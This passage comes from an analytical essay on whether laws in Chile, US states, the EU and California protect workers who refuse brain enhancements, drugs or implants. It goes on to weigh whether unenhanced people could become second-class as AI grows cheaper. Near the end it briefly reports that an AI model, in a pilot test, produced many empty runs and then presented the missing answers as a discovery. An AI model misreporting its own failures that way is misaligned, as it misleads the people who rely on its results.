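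A worker dismissed for refusing a headset has to choose between a protection action and the special labour court procedure at the start, because the Labour Code bars her from using the special procedure once she has filed a protection action over the same facts. If she wins in the labour court, she gets between six and eleven months' pay on top of the usual compensation for dismissal. She probably won't get her job back. The Code lets victims of seriously discriminatory dismissals choose reinstatement, but its list of discriminatory grounds doesn't include refusing a headset, although it does include religion and belief. Argentina's Article 9 would make her case simpler, because she would only have to prove that the company dismissed her for refusing.

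### Passed over for an enhanced rival

Tomás and Paula are analysts at a bank in Santiago. Paula buys an enhancement that works well, unlike today's headsets. She makes fewer mistakes than Tomás, and the bank promotes her. Nobody has asked Tomás to use an enhancement.

His right to integrity doesn't help him, because neither Paula nor the bank has done anything to his body or mind. The new paragraph doesn't help him either. Even the senators' first draft, which restricted what individuals could do, would have let Paula enhance herself, since she consented.

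The remaining issue is discrimination. Article 19 No. 16 of the constitution prohibits any discrimination in employment that isn't based on "personal capacity or suitability". If Paula does the work better, the bank can say that it chose her for her capacity. Tomás might reply that the capacity isn't *personal*, because it comes from a device. This argument has some force if Paula can work well only with equipment that the bank could give to anyone. But employers already reward skills acquired through expensive courses, and a court would have trouble explaining why an improvement in Paula's own concentration is less personal than her degree. No. 16 would most likely permit the promotion.

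Tomás would also struggle to get this argument before a judge. The protection action does not cover the ban on discrimination, which is in the third paragraph of No. 16. It covers only the freedom to work, to choose one's work and to make contracts, and the fourth paragraph, which limits the state's power to prohibit kinds of work. He could try the general guarantee of equality in No. 2, but a promotion based on results is hardly arbitrary.

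The Labour Code's special procedure also applies to discrimination on the grounds listed in Article 2. These include illness, disability and socioeconomic situation, but not being unenhanced. Tomás would therefore have a stronger claim if a heart condition made the device dangerous for him or if he couldn't afford it. Even then, Article 2 allows preferences based on the qualifications a job requires, and the bank would argue that accuracy is a qualification for an analyst.

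Tomás has a better case if the bank never compared his work with Paula's. Suppose the manager promoted her because she wears a headset, assuming that people who wear one must be sharper. Wearing a headset isn't a capacity, and wearing one of the devices now on sale isn't good evidence of capacity. No. 16 wouldn't permit the bank's choice, and Tomás could ask to see the error rates.

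## Employment laws already in force

Several American states have passed detailed laws about one device, the identification microchip, whereas Chile protected the brain in general terms and postponed the details. The chip is about the size of a grain of rice. It sits under the skin, usually between the thumb and forefinger, and can open a door or log its wearer into a computer. It doesn't improve memory or attention, but the laws about it are the closest existing model for a law on brain implants because they stop employers from requiring healthy workers to have a device put in their bodies.

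### Washington's one-sentence ban

Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2303* (2026), an employer may not "request, require, or coerce" any employee to have a microchip implanted, for any reason. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on 11 March, and it came into force on 11 June.

For workers, the most useful part of these laws is the ban on requesting that an employee get a chip. A worker who is asked doesn't have to show that her manager threatened her or that she had no reasonable alternative, so a court doesn't have to decide what counts as coercion. She can sue even if she refused, because the employer broke the law by asking.

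It is less clear whether the ban covers offers. Washington State House Democrats' press release *With Senate approval of Thomas' bill* (2026) said the bill also stops employers from "offering" microchip programmes, but the ban doesn't use that word. A firm that put up a notice about free chips at reception could argue that it hadn't asked anyone to get one. A bonus for staff with chips looks more like a request, because it would give people a reason to agree.

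The act counts job applicants as employees, so a job advertisement that required a chip would be illegal, even though it counts only as an offer under Nozick's test. It covers every employer with at least one employee, including the state and its cities. Workers can sue employers themselves and win an injunction, compensation, punitive damages and legal fees. Punitive damages matter because a worker who refused a chip and kept her job may have lost nothing that a court could compensate. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also lists minimum fines of $10,000 and $20,000, but the enacted text contains neither.

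The act defines a "microchip" as a device beneath the skin that contains both a unique identification number and personal information that an external scanner can retrieve. It exempts a device that helps to diagnose, monitor, treat or prevent a health condition, if the device transmits only the information needed for that purpose. A pacemaker that sends heart readings to a cardiologist is therefore exempt, unless it also reports the wearer's movements to her employer.

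### Prison terms and a mistake about Nevada

In Nevada and Alabama, an employer who requires a worker to have a microchip implanted commits a felony. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada lawmakers once again consider microchip ban* reported a proposed penalty of up to five years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both. Alabama's 2023 law, reproduced in Justia's *Involuntary Implantation of Microchip or Other Permanent Identification Marker* (2024), makes the offence a Class D felony. These penalties may deter employers, but workers in both states depend on prosecutors to enforce them.

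Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 226* (2019), as passed, bans only mandatory microchip implants and expressly lets people choose to have one. Carnegie Council's *The Rise of Preemptive Bans on Human Microchip Implants* (2024) and Davis Wright Tremaine both report that Nevada prohibits even voluntary chipping, but that was true only of a draft. The sponsor, Assemblyman Skip Daly, told a committee that he wanted an "absolute prohibition", and his draft would have made it a crime to set up a voluntary programme. Nevada Legislature's *Senate Amendment No. 767 to Assembly Bill No. 226* (2019) removed that part.

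Nevada defines "voluntarily" strictly, as "without an incentive or other inducement", and Alabama's definition is similar. A worker who gets a chip in return for a $500 bonus therefore hasn't acted voluntarily. But both states punish employers for making a chip a condition of employment, and offering a bonus doesn't clearly do that, so a prosecutor would have trouble fitting it into the offence.

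Montana is more permissive than Washington. The Montana Legislature's *Employer Requirement Of Microchip Implantation Prohibited* (2023) lets an employer ask for a chip if the worker consents in writing, and she can have it taken out within 30 days of asking. The right to removal is a sensible safeguard for a chip in the hand, but it would protect someone with electrodes in her brain much less, because removing them would require another operation on her head.

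Reports disagree about how many states have such laws. Fortune (2026) called Washington the 14th, which fits the Carnegie Council's 2024 list of 13 states. But that list includes Mississippi, whose bill died in committee on 5 March 2024 (LegiScan, *MS SB2088*, 2024). Without Mississippi, the list has 12 states and Washington is the 13th. LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026) counted "at least 11" earlier laws, which is consistent with 12. Some laws are easy to miss in a search for employment statutes. Utah Legislature's *H.B. 224*, for instance, is part of the criminal code and forbids anyone to force a radio tag on another person.

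The Mississippi bill would have been one of the more useful models for implants. It would have barred employers from dismissing workers or withholding their pay for not consenting to an implant, and required employers to accommodate those workers and pay for removing chips.

### The company that chipped its staff

Wisconsin banned compulsory microchip implants in 2006, but voluntary programmes remained legal. In 2017, Three Square Market, a Wisconsin technology company, held a "chip party" at which 41 of its 85 employees volunteered for an implant that let them open doors, log in to computers and buy snacks with a wave of the hand. The company's managers got the idea in Sweden, where Epicenter, a Stockholm office complex, had offered chips since 2015.

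More than half the staff did not get the chip, and there is no record of them being penalized. They had little to lose, because opening doors with an implanted chip doesn't help a colleague get more work done than using a badge. The episode shows that people can refuse a device that gives their colleagues no advantage, but it is poor evidence about whether they could refuse one that does.

Critics say the microchip laws address a problem that doesn't exist. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers advancing bill restricting employers from microchipping workers* found no known American case of an employer requiring a chip, and neither did the Carnegie Council. The closest case comes from Becky Harris, then a Nevada state senator, who cited an Ohio business that had asked certain employees to get a chip for access to secure areas, according to The Nevada Independent. This would be illegal in Washington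 today, but not in Montana if the employees agreed in writing.

Representative Brianna Thomas, who sponsored the Washington act, replies that the technology exists and that the power employers have over employees "makes true freedom of choice nearly impossible". Acting early is also politically easier. The Washington Senate passed the bill 48 to 0, and a ban would surely meet more resistance once companies had invested in the devices. But lawmakers who act early have to guess what the devices will be. Most of them pictured a radio tag in the hand and wrote their definitions to match.

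### A brain implant, a headset and a pill

The act defines "subcutaneously" as "beneath the skin", which covers a brain implant under the scalp even if part of it goes deeper. If a Seattle bank told its healthy analysts to get such implants, the medical exemption wouldn't help the bank unless it persuaded a court that tiredness is a health condition and that the implant prevents it.

The bank could more easily argue that its implant falls outside the rest of the definition. A wireless implant probably carries a serial number, and a recording of someone's brain activity is plausibly personal information, which the act does not define. But the implant must *contain* that information, and a "scanning device" must be able to retrieve it. A manufacturer could build an implant that passes raw signals to a phone and stores everything about the user there. An implant that only stimulated the brain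 and recorded nothing would be outside the definition.

The analysts' lawyers could point to the act's opening section, where the legislature objects to "invasive procedures as a condition of employment" and mentions "similar technology". If the definition is unclear, a judge might use those words to interpret it in the workers' favour, but can't use them to extend the act to a device that the definition plainly excludes.

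Nevada and Alabama have older wording that happens to fit brain implants better. Both states define a microchip as any device under the skin that can transmit personal information by radio, and neither requires an identification number or a scanner. Neuralink's implant communicates by Bluetooth, which is a form of radio. But these are criminal laws, and judges tend to resolve doubts about them in favour of the accused.

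A stimulation headset isn't implanted under the skin, so the Washington act doesn't apply to it. New Hampshire law might protect a worker from some headsets. Pervidio Benefits' *New York Employment Law Update* (2018) summarises that law as saying that nobody may compel a person to accept the "internal or external bodily possession" of a product that can transmit personal information. Read literally, that includes an EEG headset that sends attention scores to a manager. It also seems to include a company phone in a worker's pocket, so a court might well look for a narrower reading. On any reading, the law wouldn't cover a headset that delivers a current and transmits nothing.

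Unlike these laws, Idaho's Medical Freedom Act applies to a pill and would also apply to a stimulation headset, because the Idaho Legislature defined the interventions it covers by their effect on the person instead of by their components. The definition is broad, and Healthbeat's *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025) criticizes the act for also stopping employers, schools and health departments from requiring tests, treatments and other precautions against disease. According to Bloomberg Law's *Idaho Governor Approves Ban on School, Business Vaccine Mandates* (2025), the governor vetoed a similar bill six days before he signed this one.

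An Oklahoma bill of 2026 would go further still, creating a right to refuse any vaccine, medication, microchip, external tracker "or other manufactured product", as quoted by LexisNexis. The last phrase is so broad that a roofer could use it to refuse a hard hat.

### What American disability law offers

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) applies to employers with at least 15 employees. Most of it protects only people with disabilities, but its limits on medical questions and examinations protect other employees too. An employer may not require an employee to have a medical examination, or ask questions likely to reveal a disability, unless this is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

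EEOC guidance from 2000 applies this rule to medication. An employer generally can't ask all its staff what prescription drugs they take. But it can ask people whose work affects public safety, such as airline pilots, about drugs that could make them dangerous. In *Roe v. Cheyenne Mountain Conference Resort* (1997), a federal appeals court let an employee with no disability challenge a Colorado resort's policy requiring staff to report their prescription drugs.

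Laws that restrict employers' medical questions make it difficult to reward workers for taking modafinil. A manager who wants to pay users a bonus has to find out who they are, and the answer might reveal that someone has narcolepsy, which the drug is used to treat. A manager who can't ask also can't easily give lower ratings to workers who abstain. The protection is weakest for air traffic controllers, whose employer has a safety reason to ask, and it doesn't stop ambitious colleagues from volunteering that they take the drug.

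A headset that reads the brain may be a medical examination. The EEOC's test considers factors such as whether the equipment is medical and whether it measures the body's responses, and the agency's December 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices gave EEG as an example. If the headset is a medical examination, a bank would have to show a business necessity before requiring analysts to wear it. A trucking company worried about drivers falling asleep could show that necessity more easily. The rule doesn't restrict a headset that only delivers a current, because it doesn't examine the wearer.

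The ADA can also protect a worker from pressure to take a drug, but mainly if she has a disability. The EEOC advises employers not to require employees with disabilities to start or change treatment, because such decisions involve considerations beyond an employer's expertise. An employee with a disability who declines medication keeps her right to reasonable accommodation, a change to the job or workplace that lets her do the work, but she must still be able to perform the job's essential functions. An office worker with narcolepsy could therefore turn down modafinil and ask for scheduled naps, while a healthy colleague with no medical need for the drug has no right to accommodation.

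A healthy worker who refuses enhancement can't claim a disability, because the ADA requires a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. The official commentary on the rules excludes traits within the normal range, such as ordinary height or muscle tone, and an ordinary memory is much like these. The test for "substantially limits" compares a person with most people in the general population. If most people came to use a memory enhancer, a memory that is average today would fall below that standard. The unenhanced worker would still lack an impairment, though, because nothing in her body or mind would have gone wrong.

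An employer's low opinion of a worker who refuses enhancement does not by itself bring her under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The ADA also protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as impaired, but a manager can think a worker is slow without a stimulant and not believe that she has a disorder. A federal judge in North Carolina reasoned similarly in *Speaks v. Health Systems Management* (2022), finding that refusing a COVID-19 vaccine is not an impairment.

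Some workers can't safely use an enhancement because of a medical condition. Epilepsy might make a stimulation headset dangerous, and heart disease might rule out a stimulant. Both conditions usually count as disabilities, even if medicine controls them. An employer that required the enhancement would have to exempt such a worker or change her duties, unless that caused undue hardship. It would also have to show that a rule that screened her out was job-related and necessary. A worker who only gets headaches from modafinil probably has no disability, so the employer wouldn't have to exempt her on that basis. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since 2023, also requires reasonable accommodation for limitations connected with pregnancy.

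Even disabled workers get little protection from competitive pressure, because employers don't have to lower production standards that they apply to everyone. In an example from the ADA commentary, a firm that requires its typists to type 75 words a minute doesn't have to explain why 65 wouldn't be enough, but it must actually enforce the standard. So if enhanced rivals push a sales quota from 50 to 60, a saleswoman with a heart condition might get better software or different hours, but she would still have to make 60 sales.

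### European rights against a private employer

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to integrity and requires free and informed consent in medicine. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. In *Bauer* and *Willmeroth* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice let people rely on the Charter's right to paid leave directly against a private employer. Whether a worker could use Article 3 in the same way is an open question, so a waitress whose employer demands that she take a memory enhancer would be unwise to rely on the Charter alone.

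The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that also covers Britain, offers a more tested route. Article 8 protects private life, which includes bodily and psychological integrity. States must both respect this right and protect it against private employers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a salesman whose company had read his personal messages and fired him. It said national courts should examine whether the employer had warned the employee, whether it had good reasons, whether it could have used less intrusive means, and how serious the consequences were for him. A worker dismissed for refusing a headset could ask a national judge to examine her employer's reasons in the same way.

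A worker who refused enhancement would not always win. In *Pasquinelli and Others v. San Marino* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that moving health workers to other work or suspending them for refusing a COVID-19 vaccine was a proportionate way to protect public health. A hospital that asked surgeons to take a wakefulness drug could use some of that reasoning, but a bank that wanted faster analysts could not. Workers are still better protected than under American law, where a private Houston hospital did not have to show that requiring its nurses to be vaccinated was proportionate.

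Under European safety law, a night worker could also argue that an employer should change an exhausting schedule rather than hand out stimulants to help people bear it. A 1989 directive requires employers to combat risks at their source and adapt the work to the individual, and the Working Time Directive normally guarantees 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24.

Equal-treatment law is narrower because it prohibits discrimination only on listed grounds. The EU's 2000 directive on equality at work covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and other EU laws cover sex and ethnic origin. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the Court of Justice refused to add sickness to the directive's list by analogy, so a court would be very unlikely to add being unenhanced. As in the United States, a worker who can't safely use an enhancer may have a disability and a right to reasonable accommodation.

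Laws that protect belief may help some healthy workers whose objections are not religious. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), a British tribunal accepted that a conviction about climate change could qualify as a philosophical belief. Such a belief must be sincere, coherent and serious, concern a weighty part of human life, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. A considered conviction that nobody should alter a healthy mind might meet that test, but a simple preference for working without a stimulant would not.

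### Brain monitoring and the AI Act

Some workers already wear brain sensors. The Australian company SmartCap has supplied mining and trucking firms with headwear that uses EEG to warn drivers of fatigue. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that companies in China were using sensors in caps and helmets to monitor the emotions of production workers and others, although specialists doubted that the sensors could read emotions reliably.

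Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even when workers consent, and it would rule out most uses of the Chinese caps. But the act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotions, and gives detecting tiredness in pilots and drivers as an example. SmartCap's devices would therefore be lawful under this rule.

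It is harder to tell whether attention scores count as emotion recognition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a school that infers students' interest and attention as an example of the banned practice. By that reasoning, a bank couldn't use AI to score how absorbed its analysts are in a spreadsheet. The ban doesn't cover a headset that only delivers a current, because the headset infers nothing.

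Unlike most American privacy law, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't treat consent as free if a person can't refuse without suffering for it. Regulators doubt that employees can normally give free consent to their employers, so an employer that wants brain data from its staff needs another legal basis, such as a duty under safety law.

### Why American neural-data laws don't protect refusal

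Neural data is information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. Colorado and California added it to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws regulate what companies do with the information. The Colorado and Connecticut privacy acts don't apply to people acting as employees.

California's privacy law covers employees. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the rights it gives, including a right to limit the use of sensitive information to specified necessary purposes. A worker who wears a headset that measures attention can use that right to stop her employer from selling her scores. But if she refuses to wear it, there are no scores to limit or delete. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who use their privacy rights, but those rights don't include refusing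 to wear a device.

A newer California law comes closer to protecting refusal because it leaves employers little reason to require headsets that collect neural data. The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI-based surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer emotions. The governor signed it on 30 September, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual timetable, described in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

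California's ban has no exception for consent, so, as under Argentina's bill, ambitious workers couldn't volunteer their scores through the employer's system. For this one kind of device, the state has restricted a form of competitive pressure as well as the employer's demand. Workers could still buy headsets to train their concentration at home.

The exceptions are wide, though. The law doesn't prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety", and a trucking company would say that its fatigue headsets serve that purpose. Some defence and aviation work is also exempt. The penalty is at most $500 per violation. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that Senate amendments removed workers' right to sue. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, but it doesn't explain how they would do so.

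The table shows how far these laws protect a healthy worker who has no religious or medical reason to refuse.

| Enhancement | Employer requirement | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant pill | Idaho bans most requirements. Elsewhere in the US, the ADA limits questions about medication but gives no right to refuse. In Europe, the employer may have to justify the demand. | No protection, though European limits on working hours reduce the need for stimulants. |
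| Headset that stimulates the brain | As for the pill, but without the ADA's limits on questions. | No protection. |
| Headset that reads the brain | The ADA may require a business necessity. The EU bans inferring emotions, and California will ban collecting neural data with AI, both with safety exceptions. | The EU and California rules also stop employers from using volunteers' data. Headsets that workers use privately are unaffected. |
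| Brain implant | Idaho bans most requirements. Nevada and Alabama probably do, and Washington may, depending on the design. In Europe, the employer would need a very strong justification. | No protection. Microchip laws leave people free to choose an implant. |

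## Could people without enhancements become second-class?

A healthy worker who turns down an enhancement has almost no legal protection against rivals who accept it. Today she loses little, because current drugs and headsets do little for rested people. A much better enhancement could make her "second-class" in several senses. She might earn less than her enhanced colleagues. Employers might organise work so that she has no part in it at any wage. The law or other people's moral judgement might rank her below enhanced people.

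These losses don't always go together. An American banker in London can't vote in British general elections but earns far more than most people who can. A British citizen who can't read has the same vote as other citizens, but few employers would hire him.

Lower pay alone is a weak reason to call anyone second-class. If an enhanced saleswoman makes 60 sales a month and an unenhanced one makes 50, and both work on commission, the second earns a sixth less but keeps her job and her customers. But a pay gap can turn into exclusion. If each sale brings the firm $100 and each desk costs it $2,000 a month, the enhanced woman's sales leave $4,000 to cover her pay, and her colleague's leave $3,000. If the minimum wage is $3,500 a month, then even though the unenhanced woman's sales haven't fallen, the firm loses money by employing her.

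### How a society can disable people who haven't changed

Buchanan, Brock, Daniels and Wikler (2000) described this kind of exclusion in *From Chance to Choice*, a book about the ethics of genetic technology. They used the term "dominant cooperative scheme" for the main institutions and practices through which a society's members produce things and deal with one another. Whether someone can take part depends on how well her abilities fit the scheme's demands. Dyslexia hardly matters where nobody reads, but it is a serious handicap in an economy that depends on written documents. They distinguished impairment, a loss of normal functioning, from disability, a mismatch between a person and the scheme. On this account, a society can disable people by changing what its scheme demands.

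Buchanan and his co-authors compared choosing a scheme to a family choosing a card game. If the family plays bridge, the small children can't join in. If it plays something simple, everyone can join in, but the adults miss the game they would enjoy most. People who would be left out have an interest in being included, and everyone else has an interest in the more rewarding game. They thought justice had to weigh both interests, and they didn't claim that inclusion always outweighs the other.

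Suppose most air traffic controllers start taking a drug that lets them follow 20 aircraft at once instead of 15, and their employer redraws the airspace so that each controller handles 20. A controller who doesn't take the drug can no longer do the job safely, though her abilities haven't changed. No sensible manager would give her one of the new sectors, even though nobody has threatened her or outperformed her for a promotion. She now has a disability in the book's sense, but not under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

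Somebody decided to redraw the airspace and could have left a few sectors small. In an open market, there may be no such decision. If enhanced accountants finish audits in a week, clients come to expect that, and a firm that takes two weeks loses them.

Erler could answer that schemes have changed before, and that society was right to accept reading and computers. That is true, but governments taught children to read at public expense for generations, so most people learned as the demand for reading grew.

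### The dispute over cochlear implants

Deaf people have already had to decide whether to accept a device that would adapt them to the way other people do things. The device, a cochlear implant, turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the hearing nerve. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for children aged two and over in 1990, and the National Association of the Deaf, an American advocacy group, condemned the decision in 1991. Many people who use sign language see themselves as a linguistic minority rather than patients, a view the philosopher Robert Sparrow defended in *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005).

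Most deaf children have hearing parents, who usually want their child to share their language, so it is easy to understand why a family would choose an implant. But as more families do, fewer children learn to sign, schools for deaf pupils shrink, and people who rely on signing have fewer others to talk to. Although nobody has taken anything from them, their alternatives get worse, much as the accountant's did when one firm after another adopted a stimulant. In 2000 the association softened its position and accepted implants as one option among several.

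The comparison between cochlear implants and workplace enhancement has limits. Cochlear implants give deaf people partial access to hearing, which most people already have, and too few people use them to change what employers expect of everyone else. Parents also decide whether young children receive them, while the workers considered here are adults.

The legal treatment of deaf adults is more encouraging. Since 2008 the Americans with Disabilities Act has required courts to ignore the benefit of devices when they decide whether someone has a disability, and the statute names cochlear implants. A deaf worker who doesn't want one can still ask for an interpreter. So a society can accommodate people who decline a device, if it is willing to pay. This is easier for a small group with a recognised impairment than for a large group of healthy people who decline an enhancement.

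### Would enhanced people have a higher moral status?

Moral status is the standing that determines how others must treat a being for its own sake. If enhancement raised it, an unenhanced person might have a weaker claim than an enhanced person to be rescued from a fire. Buchanan was sceptical of this possibility in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On the view he favours, people have full moral status because they can respond to moral reasons and hold one another to account. Everyone whose ability to do this passes a threshold has the same status, so someone who reasons twice as well as her neighbour doesn't have a higher moral status.

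The philosopher Nicholas Agar replied in 2013 that people already rank stones, mice and humans in ascending order, and have no good reason to assume that the ranking stops with humans. Beings of higher status might have a capacity that ordinary people can't understand. This is possible, but the argument extends a pattern from very few cases and gives no reason to think that better concentration or memory would be that capacity.

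Buchanan was more concerned that unenhanced people would lose rights than that they would lose moral status. Children matter as much as adults, yet they can't vote or sign most contracts because the law treats them as not competent enough. If enhanced people built institutions that only they could follow, they might judge unenhanced adults not competent enough either. Exclusion from those institutions could then lead to lower legal status, even if everyone agreed that all persons have equal worth.

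A legislature that reserved votes or contracts for enhanced people would be making a political choice, not one that the technology made necessary. History gives reason to distrust that choice. Democracies don't give physicists extra votes, even though citizens already differ enormously in ability. A test of competence can also be a pretext, as it was when officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting.

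### The argument that AI leaves no choice

Some people think competition from AI will push unenhanced workers out whatever legislatures decide. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI raises the performance that employers expect.
2. Enhancement, or merging with machines, lets people meet the higher standard.
3. Many people will therefore enhance or merge.
4. People who don't will lose their place.

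Elon Musk's version concerns the human race more than the labour market. He says Neuralink exists to let people become "symbiotic with AI", because "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge* that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet, so the best outcome is for humans and AI to become one team. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media steer what people do and feel. He said it could involve electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot. Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, the company exploring ultrasound interfaces.

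If friendship with a chatbot counts as merging, almost anyone can merge without surgery, so the argument no longer shows that people who refuse an implant are at risk. That conclusion depends on Musk's claim that a direct connection to the brain achieves something a keyboard can't.

### How fast is a person without a keyboard?

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gathers nearly a century of measurements of how much information human behaviour carries, counted in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

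Her fingers might be limiting her speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people mainly take information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. If muscles set the limit, people should absorb information much faster than they express it, and in these tests they don't.

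The table compares these rates with those of two implants that Zheng and Meister cite. The figure for decoded speech comes from applying their typing formula to its speed of 62 words a minute.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speaking at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Studying a cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 18 |
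| Implant that decodes intended handwriting | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech | 5 |

Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first implant recipient had reached 8 bits per second in a test of clicking on targets, while the company's engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. That is a large gain for someone who can't move his hands, but a healthy worker who had brain surgery to get the same implant would be slightly slower with it than with a mouse.

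Implants will improve, so their maximum speed matters more than their current speed. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. That figure isn't exact, since their own list of measurements includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published on the website of the implant company Paradromics, puts the limit below 50. But a worker without an implant can already communicate at the speed of speech by dictating.

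Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all these rates come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Nobody has measured such a stream. Jiang expects real but limited gains, partly because an implant with more electrodes also picks up words that its wearer is reading, holding back or only considering. The wearer then has to choose which words to send. A trader, for example, would need to take time to confirm each order so that her implant didn't place one whenever she thought about it.

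An implant also can't simply load a skill. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose playing depends on the shape of her hands, her muscle control and years of correcting her own mistakes. A pattern copied from her brain wouldn't match another person's hands.

In most office jobs, speed of expression isn't the main constraint. Suppose an analyst spends an eight-hour day on a 2,000-word report. At 120 words a minute, typing it takes about 17 minutes, or 3.5% of her day, and she spends the rest reading, checking and deciding what to write. An implant that transmitted her words instantly would save her those 17 minutes.

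Advocates of merging can reply that the gain comes from the connected AI. That is probably right, but her unenhanced colleague can consult the same AI on a screen. The connection adds little if all it adds is speed. If the AI does the thinking for both of them, the bank may question whether it needs to employ either.

A drug or device could still let people meet a higher standard by improving their judgement rather than their speed. A grandmaster's chess move carries no more bits of information than a beginner's, but it is a much better move. Today's enhancers don't come close to doing this, so the next step of the argument has to assume one that can.

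### How long would a doubling last?

If a future enhancer doubled a worker's output, a bank that paid $60 for each of her reports would pay $30. Meanwhile, AI keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

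Suppose, for now, that an AI can write equally good reports, also costs $60 per report today, and gets cheaper at this rate, by a factor of 13 each year. After t years it costs 60 ÷ 13ᵗ dollars. It reaches $30 when 13ᵗ = 2, so t = ln 2 ÷ ln 13 = 0.693 ÷ 2.565 = 0.27 years, or a little over three months. Until then, the enhanced analyst is cheaper than the AI, while her unenhanced colleague is cheaper only if he accepts a pay cut. Afterwards the AI is cheaper than both. A year from now it costs $4.62, and an analyst would have to work 13 times as fast as she did before enhancement to match it. The typing implant's 3.5% saving would keep an analyst cheaper than the AI for about five days.

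An enhancement raises a worker's output once, while the price of AI keeps falling, so the advantage from even a tenfold gain in output would last less than 11 months.

The answer depends heavily on how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, a doubling lasts more than five months. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, so a doubling would last between three and a half and five months.

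In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) averaged over the whole market instead of following the cheapest model, and found a much slower fall. Zhu compared 21,024 list prices, adjusted for each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price of a token, the small chunk of text AI companies charge by, fell by about 40% a year. At that pace a doubling would last about 16 months, though the uncertainty ranges from nine months to more than six years. An employer with a particular job to do will look for the cheapest model that can do it, so the faster estimates fit the bank's decision better.

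### Why a test score isn't a job

The calculation assumed that an AI can write the analyst's report. A falling price matters only once the work is good enough, and benchmark questions are much tidier than jobs. They are short, they include all the information needed, and a computer can mark the answers. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on tasks that staff at their research group do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for an employee's work, which the researchers count as failure because a manager would have sent back every piece they produced. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then presented the missing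 answers as a discovery about the models it was testing. However, the researchers had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees.

AI agents are also improving quickly at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often they complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, at least as well as the professional who was paid for them. The best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the test came out and 15.8% in the latest results. The remaining 84% is little comfort to an illustrator because that share is shrinking so quickly.

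As long as an AI's work needs correction, the employer also has to pay someone to check it. Suppose an AI's draft of a report costs $10 and an analyst's time to check it costs $30. If the price of the draft falls 13-fold, the total drops only from $40 to about $31, because the analyst still costs $30. Even before counting human checking, Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, though the data covered too few models to test the 13-fold estimate.

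If enhancement let the analyst check twice as fast, the total cost would fall from $31 to $16. The cheaper the AI becomes, the larger the share of the cost an enhanced checker can save. Cheap AI therefore makes enhancement more valuable in jobs where a person is the bottleneck, but pointless in jobs the AI can do alone.

### Where employers still need people

Erler similarly argued that nobody will press drivers to take modafinil if self-driving trucks replace them, but that enhancement will keep its appeal in jobs that still need people.

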